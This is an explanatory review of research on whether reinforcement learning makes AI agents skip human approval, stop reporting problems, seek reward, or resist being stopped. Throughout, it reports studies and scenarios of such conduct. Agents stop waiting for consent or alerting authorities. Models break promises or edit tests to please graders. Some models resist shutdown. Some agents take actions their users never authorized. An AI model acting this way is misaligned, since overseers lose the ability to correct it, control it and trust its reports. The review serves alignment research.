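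Researchers have also found learning methods that don't teach agents to avoid interruption. An agent can learn to stay away from people who interrupt it, because interrupted attempts tend to earn less reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes work by Orseau and Armstrong on variants of popular reinforcement learning algorithms that avoid this problem. Q-learning and related methods value each action as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so the agent effectively disregards the possibility that someone will change its behavior.

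The comparison method that trained K2-Horizon instead reinforces the agent's own attempts according to how they turned out, including interrupted ones. If a training task ended with a score of 0 whenever the manager said stop, attempts that kept the manager uninformed would score higher. The agent could then learn to avoid the manager even if doing so gained it nothing beyond the episode.

Longer tasks weaken the argument further. With 20 invoices in an episode, spending five turns to switch off the approval screen would save 15 turns overall. An agent that works through the night, as some programming agents now do, has many later steps in which it could benefit from gaining control early. The agent doesn't need to care about what happens after the episode, because the episode itself is long enough for it to benefit.

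*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the same point with a version of the off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the harmful one, and the human tells it to shut off. If the game had only one round, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing the other action, even though its only goal is to help the human.

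Letting the human also say "wait" is a small change that fixes this. A human who wants the robot to try something else will then say "wait", so the robot has no reason to ignore an order to shut off. The essay also notes that its disobedient robots rarely carry out the action the human has just rejected. They usually pause or look for an alternative, which is much less dangerous than going ahead.

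Frequent questions become costly in long tasks too. If each question costs 1, an accounts agent that asked before each of 100 steps would spend ten times the value of the payment. A sensible agent would ask less often, perhaps about a whole plan. But people find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so their answers are less reliable and the agent has less reason to follow them.

Training on short tasks doesn't guarantee good behavior on long ones either. An agent might learn to clear obstacles early because that helps it finish, and keep doing so in a deployment that lasts months. In short episodes, an agent that cares only about the current task could earn the same score as one that also cares about later tasks, so the argument about episodes shows only that training doesn't favor caring about later tasks. Whether agents come to care about reward at all is a separate question.

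### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control for reasons that have little to do with training. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

The essay distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but a hospital or bank still has to test it, reorganize work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The essay treats highly consequential tasks separately from ordinary ones. It predicts that people and organizations will mostly keep control, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs.

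An important part of the essay's case was that people used AI for little of their work. Its figures from August 2024 show that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The blogger oliviahelens quotes these figures in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and objects that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. That objection matters more for human control than the exact speed does, because people could hand over decisions gradually and still find them hard to take back.

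Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 88 percent of organizations had adopted AI, but the share deploying agents was still in single digits across nearly all business functions. This fits the prediction that organizations would be slower to delegate actions than to buy AI tools. The figures only measure adoption, so they don't show how the early adopters divide decisions between agents and people.

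Poor reliability may be one reason for the delay. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a proposal for measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. An agent that handles 95 percent of invoices correctly may still be unusable if nobody can predict which 5 percent it will get wrong. If reliability improves, this reason for keeping people involved will weaken.

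Judging by Anthropic's figures on its own work, software and AI research have moved much faster than most fields. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that capabilities in both areas were advancing very rapidly, but still considered the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

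That condition matters because a discontinuity of this kind would begin in AI research, where people have also delegated unusually fast. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about jobs, though, and people could keep their jobs while making fewer of the important decisions.

Narayanan still held the broader view in the autumn. *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, introduced it as the view that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, described people's use of generative AI as so normal that it was boring. We can't infer much about high-stakes agents from either point, since someone who uses a chatbot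 to plan dinner hasn't given up an important decision.

Slow adoption would give companies and regulators time to discover that an agent skips its manager, and to fix the problem while few firms depend on the agent. It wouldn't change what the agent's training rewarded. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as partly a recommendation. They say AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of. In the keynote, Narayanan urged AI researchers to set clear boundaries on how much of their work AI does, and warned of a stronger political backlash if they simply accept that AI will do much of that work.

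## Does training make agents ask and report less?

Researchers can test how training affects whether an agent involves people by giving the same model the same test at different stages. In a handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 that did something like this, some of the trained agents asked or reported less than before, and others asked more.

### When the customer's "yes" gets lost

Bao and colleagues trained two small models, with about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). In one set of tasks, the agent served simulated customers of an online shop, and its reward depended on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. One version of the agent trained with customers' complete replies. For other versions, the researchers hid each sentence of a customer's reply with a probability of 20 or 40 percent, and the agent saw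 only that something was inaudible.

When the lost sentence was the customer's "yes", the larger agent asked again 74 percent of the time before training and went ahead 18 percent of the time. After training with customers whose messages always got through, it went ahead 78 percent of the time. The same training raised its success rate with such customers from 46.7 to 53.9 percent, so a developer who watched only the score would have seen an improvement.

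A check of the final database can't distinguish an agent that waited for a "yes" from one that didn't. In the payment example, the agent would pay the invoice even though the finance manager's reply arrived garbled. However, the customers in this test had agreed, so going ahead was what they wanted. The test doesn't show what the agent would have done after a garbled "no". Bao and colleagues mention the result briefly as a side effect of training and give no margin of error for it.

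The agents did ask for information they needed. Bao and colleagues examined 5,210 training conversations in which customers' sentences went missing 40 percent of the time. When the lost words included a detail such as an order number or email address, the agent asked about it in 76 percent of cases. A different version of the agent ignored the lost "yes", so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the contrast makes sense, because an agent can process a return without permission but often can't without the order number.

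Training an agent with customers whose communication was patchy also led customers to say more. In later tests with perfect communication, customers spoke 28.7 sentences per conversation with this agent, compared with 19.1 with the agent trained on perfect communication, and the conversations took no more turns. But the first agent completed only 47.1 percent of those tasks.

The earlier experiment, in which the agent was told to expect incomplete replies, used a second set of tasks that involved booking restaurants, hotels and trains. The instruction led the agent to ask many more questions but hardly improved its success. With 40 percent of sentences missing, it raised the success rate by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and lowered it by 1.2 points for the trained one. Both changes were within the noise.

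The researchers also tried adding a bonus of 0.1 to the reward. One version rewarded any attempt to repair a gap, and a stricter one rewarded only repairs that recovered something lost. After 40 more steps of training, neither version had changed how often the agent made repairs or how often it succeeded on 100 new tasks.

The bonuses failed partly because they rarely changed how attempts at the same task compared. The broader bonus gave a different signal from the task reward in only 6.6 percent of groups of attempts, and the stricter one did so in only 1.9 percent. More than a third of the broader bonuses also went to routine questions unrelated to a gap. A larger or better-targeted bonus might have worked, as it did in other studies.

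### Training that increased asking

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can make agents ask more. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on research tasks and on programming tasks that involved finding which functions in a piece of software needed changing. Before training, the agent asked at least one question in 50 percent of the vaguely worded programming tasks and 51 percent of the vaguely worded research tasks. After training, it asked in 100 percent and 85 percent, respectively. It still rarely asked when the instructions were precise.

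The reward for asking questions was small. It added 0.05 if the user could answer all of them easily, and subtracted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research. Most of the incentive to ask probably came from the task itself, because the vague instructions left out details the agent needed. As mentioned earlier, burdensome questions rose without the penalties, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that rewarding finished tasks stops agents from asking.

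However, training on task success alone made the agent worse at respecting users' preferences. Each simulated user had a preference about how the agent should behave, and some of these concerned the number or timing of questions. Among sessions in which the agent asked anything, the share that respected the user's preference fell from 69 to 57 percent in programming and from 65 to 48 percent in research. An agent can thus ask plenty of questions while becoming worse at following instructions about when to ask them, which are the instructions that matter for reserved decisions.

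Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent and two others across 300 sessions. The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of its sessions, compared with 35 percent for the others. People thought it asked about the right number of questions 79 percent of the time, although some complained that the questions were excessive or generic. The agent solved 71 percent of the problems, compared with 70 percent before this training. So the change in asking carried over to real people, but most of the gain in success did not.

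Paying for questions directly can also work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of necessary information in each. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, could put questions to a program that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. It earned 0.3 for a question about one of the gaps and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, a question was worth asking if its chance of being relevant, $p$, satisfied

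$$0.3p - 0.1(1 - p) > 0 \quad \text{or} \quad p > 25\%$$

The researchers trained on 120 tasks in each field and tested on 30 others. The trained model found more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming, and vice versa. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to notice what it doesn't know, but the effect of ordinary training is still unknown, because this training rewarded questions and used tasks that were practically impossible to complete without asking them.

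Agents can also learn to ask useless questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that rewarded an agent for the information it got from a simulated user. The agent soon learned to repeat vague questions, which earned a high reward in training but failed on harder tasks that required precise details. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user. A finance manager whose agent kept asking "Is there anything else I should know?" would have very little control over the payment despite frequent contact with the agent.

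### What developers did about needless questions

Something similar happened in a much larger commercial model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. Reflection first trained two specialist models, one for agent work such as programming and one for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and then trained a single model to imitate both.

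The specialist in helpfulness practiced using software tools to serve customers or act as a personal assistant. In 59 percent of the tool-use tasks, it talked to a simulated user, who sometimes left out information at the start. Some tasks required the specialist to ask for the rest. An attempt scored 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

After this training, the developers noticed unnecessary follow-up questions in other kinds of conversation. They added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalized holding back an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The unnecessary questions then became less common.

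Reflection gives no rates for either change, so we can't tell how large they were. The cause is also uncertain. Before its reinforcement learning, the specialist learned by imitating demonstrations, about 17 percent of which were written examples of collaboration with users. That imitation could have contributed to the habit.

Composer's developers also changed its reward after it began asking too many questions. In both cases, a company saw an annoying behavior in its product and trained against it. Asking too little is harder to notice, because a user who never receives a question may not know there was anything to decide. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that developers' corrections could reduce asking more often than they increase it.

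### Stopping too soon

An agent may keep asking questions but stop before it has learned enough. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, an agent has to work out which object a user means, which sometimes takes two or three questions. The researchers repeated their outcome-based training several times from different random starting points, and the agent kept asking questions in every run. But in one run, it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three.

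A second training method had a milder form of the same problem. Its agents asked the right number of questions in 64.7 percent of the two-question cases and 34.2 percent of the three-question cases. A model trained only to imitate examples did so in 89.1 and 66.7 percent. A third method did better on the three-question cases, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents stop early.

The user an agent trains with can also affect when it stops asking questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares models trained with patient and impatient simulated users. The researchers removed details from each request. In one test, the model had a fixed budget of one question per missing detail. In the other, it could ask up to twice that many and stop at any point.

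Both models learned to ask much more useful questions. With a patient user and a fixed budget, training improved their scores by about 50 points. But when they could choose when to stop, they generally asked too few questions. The model trained on patient users got answers to 1.86 fewer questions on average than it did with the fixed budget, and the model trained on impatient users got answers to 4.78 fewer. Both were tested with patient users, so the second model seems to have learned in training to stop early.

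Rewarding questions may not be enough to make an agent that has stopped asking start again. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that gives extra reward for informative questions and compares five attempts at each task. If none of the five contains a question that earns this reward, the method works like ordinary outcome-based training. If an agent asked in 5 percent of its attempts, about 77 percent of the groups of five attempts would contain no question. The researchers therefore first had the model imitate conversations in which an assistant asks for clarification.

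### Reports to people outside the team

Training on results gives an agent little reason to report problems to an outsider, because reporting usually can't help it finish its task, though asking a question can. The most detailed measurements of such reports are in *Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at General Reasoning, a company that trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run whole teams of agents.

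One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents divide up the work, talk on a shared message board and have a time limit. Training gives every agent the same advantage, based on the team's result, regardless of how much each contributed. The company trained the model for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and simulated betting markets.

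At each of ten points between step 50 and step 200, the researchers ran groups of agents through three fictional situations, 30 times each. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task they couldn't solve. In the third, they were engineers who had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In all three, they could also alert a human authority.

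| Situation | Agents that did the harmful thing | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | None | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Joining a cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 20% of runs at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 and none from step 186 |
| Signing a doctored safety report | At most 1% of engineers at each point | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |

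In the first situation, between 88 and 98 percent of agents at each point considered overriding the humans, but none did so in 300 runs. That would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1 percent. The sharp drop in reporting is far too large to be chance, even with only 30 runs at each point.

The results for the safety report are harder to interpret because reporting fell by almost half, recovered completely, and then dipped again. The difference between the first and last measurements isn't statistically significant. If the researchers had stopped at step 170, they would have found a large decline in all three situations, but a trend in an agent's behavior partway through training may not last.

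The agents were mostly aware that they could report. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the people who ran the evaluation in 97 to 100 percent of runs up to step 180, though by then the agents almost never did so. At step 200, the share of runs in which any agent considered it had fallen to 70 percent.

Refusing to take part in a fraud may not stop it if the agent doesn't also report it. Suppose the accounts agent recognized the fraudulent invoice and declined to pay it, but didn't tell the finance manager. Someone else at the company might pay it the next day. Being informed is the weakest form of human input, but the stronger forms depend on it, because a manager can't use them on a problem they don't know about.

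Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded contact with anyone outside the team. Some of their other measurements fit this explanation. During training, the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to about 60 percent. Communication that could improve the team's result became more common, so the decline in reporting wasn't just part of a general drop in communication.

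A game in which agents could pay into a common fund gives less clear support. When agents could punish those who gave nothing, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. Without punishment, contributions were at about 50 percent at step 50, rose to 81 percent at step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and ended at about 50 percent again. Training did not steadily reduce every unrewarded behavior.

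The decline in reporting could have other causes. The agents may have learned from the time limit to skip anything that wasn't urgent, or the model may have become more likely to treat such situations as fiction. Zarov and colleagues say their experiments don't isolate the cause. They had no measurement from before reinforcement learning, since the earliest test was at step 50. They also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the shared team reward mattered or whether any outcome reward would have had the same effect.

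In the last three tests of the cyberattack scenario, a different version of the model played the agents who urged the others to join in. This change can't explain the main decline, because reporting had already fallen to 3 percent or less by then.

### Cause, model size and stakes

Training can change how much an agent involves people. When the same "yes" from a customer was lost, the untrained and trained versions of the shop agent mostly did opposite things. But during training, customers always got through and the reward checked only the database, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Comparing patient and impatient users gives better evidence about a specific cause, as does training the programming agent without penalties for burdensome questions. These experiments show that the simulated user and the penalties for questions both affect how much an agent asks.

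Across the studies, agents tended to ask more when an answer could raise their score. The clearest declines were in waiting for confirmation when waiting didn't count toward the score, and in reporting to outsiders who had no effect on it. We would expect this pattern if what training reinforced depended on how useful human input was and how much it hindered the agent. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and none varied only how much asking for permission hindered the agent.

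Model size doesn't explain the differences. Confirmation declined in a model with 4 billion parameters and reporting declined in one with 120 billion, while asking increased in models with 32, 36 and 501 billion. The studies measured different behaviors, so they can't show how size affects any one behavior.

A model's size probably affects how useful its questions are. When Bao and colleagues asked their 4-billion-parameter agents which booking details a customer hadn't yet provided, the agents listed 62 to 65 percent of the missing details, but also 53 to 58 percent of the details they already had. A 120-billion-parameter model listed 75 percent of the missing details and only 2 percent of those it already had. Some of the labels in this test were wrong, so the figures are rough. Extra questions didn't help the small agents, but that result may not hold for larger ones.

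Frontier models may also behave differently because they receive much more training. Zarov and colleagues estimate that they used several orders of magnitude less computing power for reinforcement learning than a frontier developer would. Reporting of the doctored safety report fell and recovered within 200 steps, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from their results to a far longer training run.

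No real money or safety depended on any of these decisions. The worst the shop agent could do was mishandle a simulated order, and the questions in the programming studies were about missing information rather than authority. Only the team experiments included scenarios with serious harm. The agents in those experiments almost always refused to cause it, but their reporting fell most in the situation where they could have taken control from humans, which was arguably the most serious of the three.

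## Do trained habits become goals that an agent protects?

An accounts agent that never consults the finance manager may only have a habit of paying matched invoices, or it may be pursuing a goal, such as settling invoices or getting a high reward. Only an agent with a goal might have a reason to resist an order to stop, though an agent with a habit could keep paying if its training never included such an order.

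Developers would also need different remedies for a habit and for reward-seeking. They can weaken a habit by changing what training rewards. After the same change, an agent that seeks reward might learn what graders now check and still skip the manager wherever it expects no check. A company that suspected this would want controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as requiring the manager's own signature before its bank releases large sums.

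### Turner's argument about reward

Cohen and colleagues' argument about the magic box depends on something like the assumption that an agent trained with rewards must want reward. Alex Turner, a researcher who helped prove the power-seeking theorem, rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward.

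Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce such an agent, because reward is a number the training algorithm uses to decide which of the agent's computations to strengthen, not something the agent receives and enjoys. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI system that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the center of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the link between the detector and the grabbing, even if the system has no concept of reward. In the same way, training could strengthen a link between "invoice matches order" and "pay" without making the accounts agent care about its score.

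Turner later added that the argument is about methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it learn a model that predicts rewards. The comparison of attempts described earlier is one of these methods.

The argument shows that agents don't automatically come to want reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will. Working out what the grader checks and then doing it is also a computation that leads to rewarded actions, so training would strengthen it like any other. Cheating on a test isn't conclusive evidence that an agent wants reward, because an agent that writes the expected answers into its code may be seeking reward or may just have learned one trick that works on tests.

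### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

The opposing argument is that training favors strategies that work in many situations. A reward-seeking AI works out what the grader wants, which helps with nearly every task, while a habit of paying matched invoices is useless for repairing software. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its mathematical toy model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

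Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. A trait is any property of a model's behavior that can become more or less common during training. The framework quantifies the training pressures that change a trait's frequency, and the researchers tested it on several RL setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

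A simplified calculation, separate from the framework's own equations, shows what such a pressure is. Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's attempts at a task have some trait, and that a small update makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The share then changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta \, p \, (1 - p) \left( \bar{A}_{\text{with}} - \bar{A}_{\text{without}} \right)$$

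Here $\eta$ is the size of the update, and the two $\bar{A}$ terms are the average advantages of attempts with and without the trait. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the agent asked the manager in four. Those four had an average advantage of −0.38, and the other four had +0.38. If $\eta$ is 0.1, one update lowers the share of attempts in which the agent asks from 50 to about 48 percent.

The trait can spread without causing the higher score. If an agent happened to think about its grader mainly in attempts where it also worked carefully, thinking about the grader would spread along with the careful work. A trait changes slowly while it is rare, because $p(1 - p)$ is then close to zero.

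This formula covers a single task. Variety matters because a general strategy can gain from training on every task, while a habit gains only from the tasks it suits. Suppose an agent has 12 rounds of training, and each round doubles the strength of whatever works in that round's environment. Each environment has its own habit, which starts with a strength of 1. Seeking reward works in every environment but starts with a strength of 0.001.

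| Environments | Rounds in each | Final strength of each habit | Final strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 4.1 |

Reward-seeking ends up equally strong in every row. It overtakes the habits at about six environments because each habit gets less practice.

This example assumes that training strengthens even very rare strategies, but an algorithm that learns from sampled attempts can reinforce only strategies that appear in those attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested small models in an artificial world where they sometimes had to switch to a new action after failing. The models learned the new action and applied it widely if the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with it was above a threshold. Below that threshold, the models kept the old behavior.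 A strategy that appeared in one of every 10,000 attempts would occur in only about 80 of 100,000 groups of eight. However, the largest model had 85 million parameters, and the researchers' formula didn't predict results for new model sizes. Large language models are also trained on text about graders and rewards, so reward-seeking may not start out rare.

A more basic problem is that trying to do what the user wants also works on nearly every task, just as seeking reward does. Training on varied tasks could strengthen either strategy, and the two score the same whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Reward-seeking scores higher only when the grader rewards something else, such as when a checker accepts a payment that the manager would have blocked. The argument therefore depends on how often graders are wrong, as well as on how varied the tasks are.

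### What happened during o3's training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reward-seeking grew during a real training run. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards change its behavior. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

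The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers, because a capable model may suspect a test if it is simply told what the grader wants. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no example of a model's behavior to imitate. If the copies' coding style followed the grader's preference in both cases, they couldn't just have been trying to please users.

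The documents had to describe the parties as wanting opposing things. In preliminary experiments with documents about only one party, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse that style.

The researchers compared four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. Choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which is evidence against the explanation that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

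In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
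|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of these documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished or that the leadership wanted honesty therefore changed little. But learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise in 91 percent of attempts. The gap between the early and late versions appeared again in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

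Models that had learned to cheat responded more strongly to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so these models seem to have learned something broader than the specific cheats.

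These results are strong evidence against the idea that RL leaves only habits that take no account of graders. They don't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since the tests never made it choose between finishing a task without reward and getting reward without finishing it. The results also come from short programming tasks and a single training run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model.

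Other companies' models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were harder to cheat on. This difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is evidence that the representation affected the model's behavior even when its written reasoning didn't mention a grader.

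### When a reward-seeker would resist

A reward-seeking agent wouldn't necessarily try to exclude humans. The late version of o3 kept its promise when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. An accounts agent with the same disposition would probably wait for the manager's approval wherever it expected a grader to check for it. It would also obey an order to stop if it expected obedience to score well. But because its deference would depend on what it expected a grader to check, it might stop deferring in unusual or poorly monitored decisions.

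How much such an agent would gain from lasting control depends on what it wants. An agent that cared only about today's invoices would have little reason to secure access to the payment system for next year. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

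An agent might also seek reward as a means to another goal. As in Cotra's scenario, it could try to satisfy its graders to avoid being retrained while it waited for a chance to pursue that goal. Once graders could no longer affect the goal, the agent would have no reason to keep pleasing them. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both kinds of agent, because both respond to a grader that is present. Their results therefore can't show whether o3 would have protected anything from its developers.

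Which remedies work depends partly on whether an agent has goals or only habits. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an agent what it wants when that takes few resources, and withholding it if the agent acts dangerously. The agent would then gain less by taking power from its developers. This might work on an agent that wants a high score on each task. It would be far less useful against an agent whose ambition would take many resources to satisfy, or against an agent with only a habit, because that agent wants nothing a developer could offer.

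Flawed training may produce some unwanted motivation, and a related proposal is to control which one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that an agent that learns to cheat develops this motivation instead of a desire for long-term power. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason to think this is possible. Training determines an agent's motivations less firmly than its actions, so developers may have some freedom to choose the motivations.

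### Observations that would tell a habit from a goal

To tell habits and goals apart, researchers have to change something that affects one but not the other. The table shows how three accounting agents that behave identically on an ordinary day would most likely respond to such changes.

| Change | Habit of paying matched invoices | Goal of getting reward | Goal of settling invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
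| The manager orders a stop | Stops | Stops if it expects obedience to score well | May look for a way to continue |
| The payment system fails | Stops or keeps retrying | May just mark the invoice as paid | Looks for another way to pay |
| Graders start penalizing unapproved payments | Keeps paying until retrained | Asks once it learns of the change | Keeps paying unless this would get it stopped |
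| The company plans to retrain it to pay less often | Does nothing | Does nothing unless it expects to lose reward | May try to prevent the retraining |

A single response can mislead us about whether an agent has a goal or only a habit. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which unfinished tasks led some frontier models to resist being shut down. An agent with a goal would do this, but a strong habit of finishing tasks could have the same effect. Habit becomes a less likely explanation if the agent tries several different ways to keep going and stops trying once someone else has finished the task.

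Preparing to resist being stopped would be stronger evidence of a protected goal than reacting to an attempt to stop the agent. Suppose an accounts agent spent several turns copying its passwords to another machine before anyone had mentioned stopping it. The copying wouldn't help it pay invoices, so ordinary training would have discouraged it. The agent might still be imitating a story about a rogue AI system that it had read in pretraining. Researchers could check by varying whether the copies would help the agent continue after being stopped. An agent with a goal should stop making copies when they are useless, whereas an imitator would probably keep making them.

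The absence of such behavior is harder to interpret. None of the Avalon-M1 agents took control from the human committee, but an agent that recognized the scenario as fiction or expected its attempt to fail wouldn't have done so either. Højmark and colleagues found that when models were told that the grader and the user wanted different things, they sometimes suspected a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, took the conflict for a test and wrote the code in the style the user preferred. Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids much of this problem, but the researchers are unsure that it will keep working if future models can detect the change.

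### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to judge the risk from their models before researchers can settle what motivates those models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe was low as of July. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would limit much of the harm.

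METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

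The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing would apply whether the models had habits or goals, since a model that couldn't overcome its developer's controls would pose little risk of catastrophe either way. That reason would weaken as models became more capable. An agent that handles accounts needs much less ability to get around one distracted manager than to escape a laboratory, so agents could already be bypassing people in ordinary work even if the risk of catastrophe is low.

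## Do current agents make decisions their users had reserved?

AI agents sometimes make decisions that their users had kept for themselves. Researchers have provoked this many times in simulated offices and software projects, and it also happens in real use. The evidence comes from agents that had already been trained, so it shows how they behave but not whether training made them behave that way.

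### Unauthorized actions in simulated tasks

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions the request didn't cover. In the payment example, the request might be to settle this month's invoices, and the uncovered action would be paying more than $50,000 without the finance manager. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, healthcare and travel.

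In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had only allowed it to consult the forum.

The test environment doesn't block the unauthorized action, and the agent can always complete the task without it. The agent can also message a simulated user. The user never writes first, but explains what they want if asked and refuses any unauthorized action the agent proposes.

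Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations. A language model judged whether each run included an unauthorized action. A person checked 100 of the runs and agreed with the model's judgment on 97.

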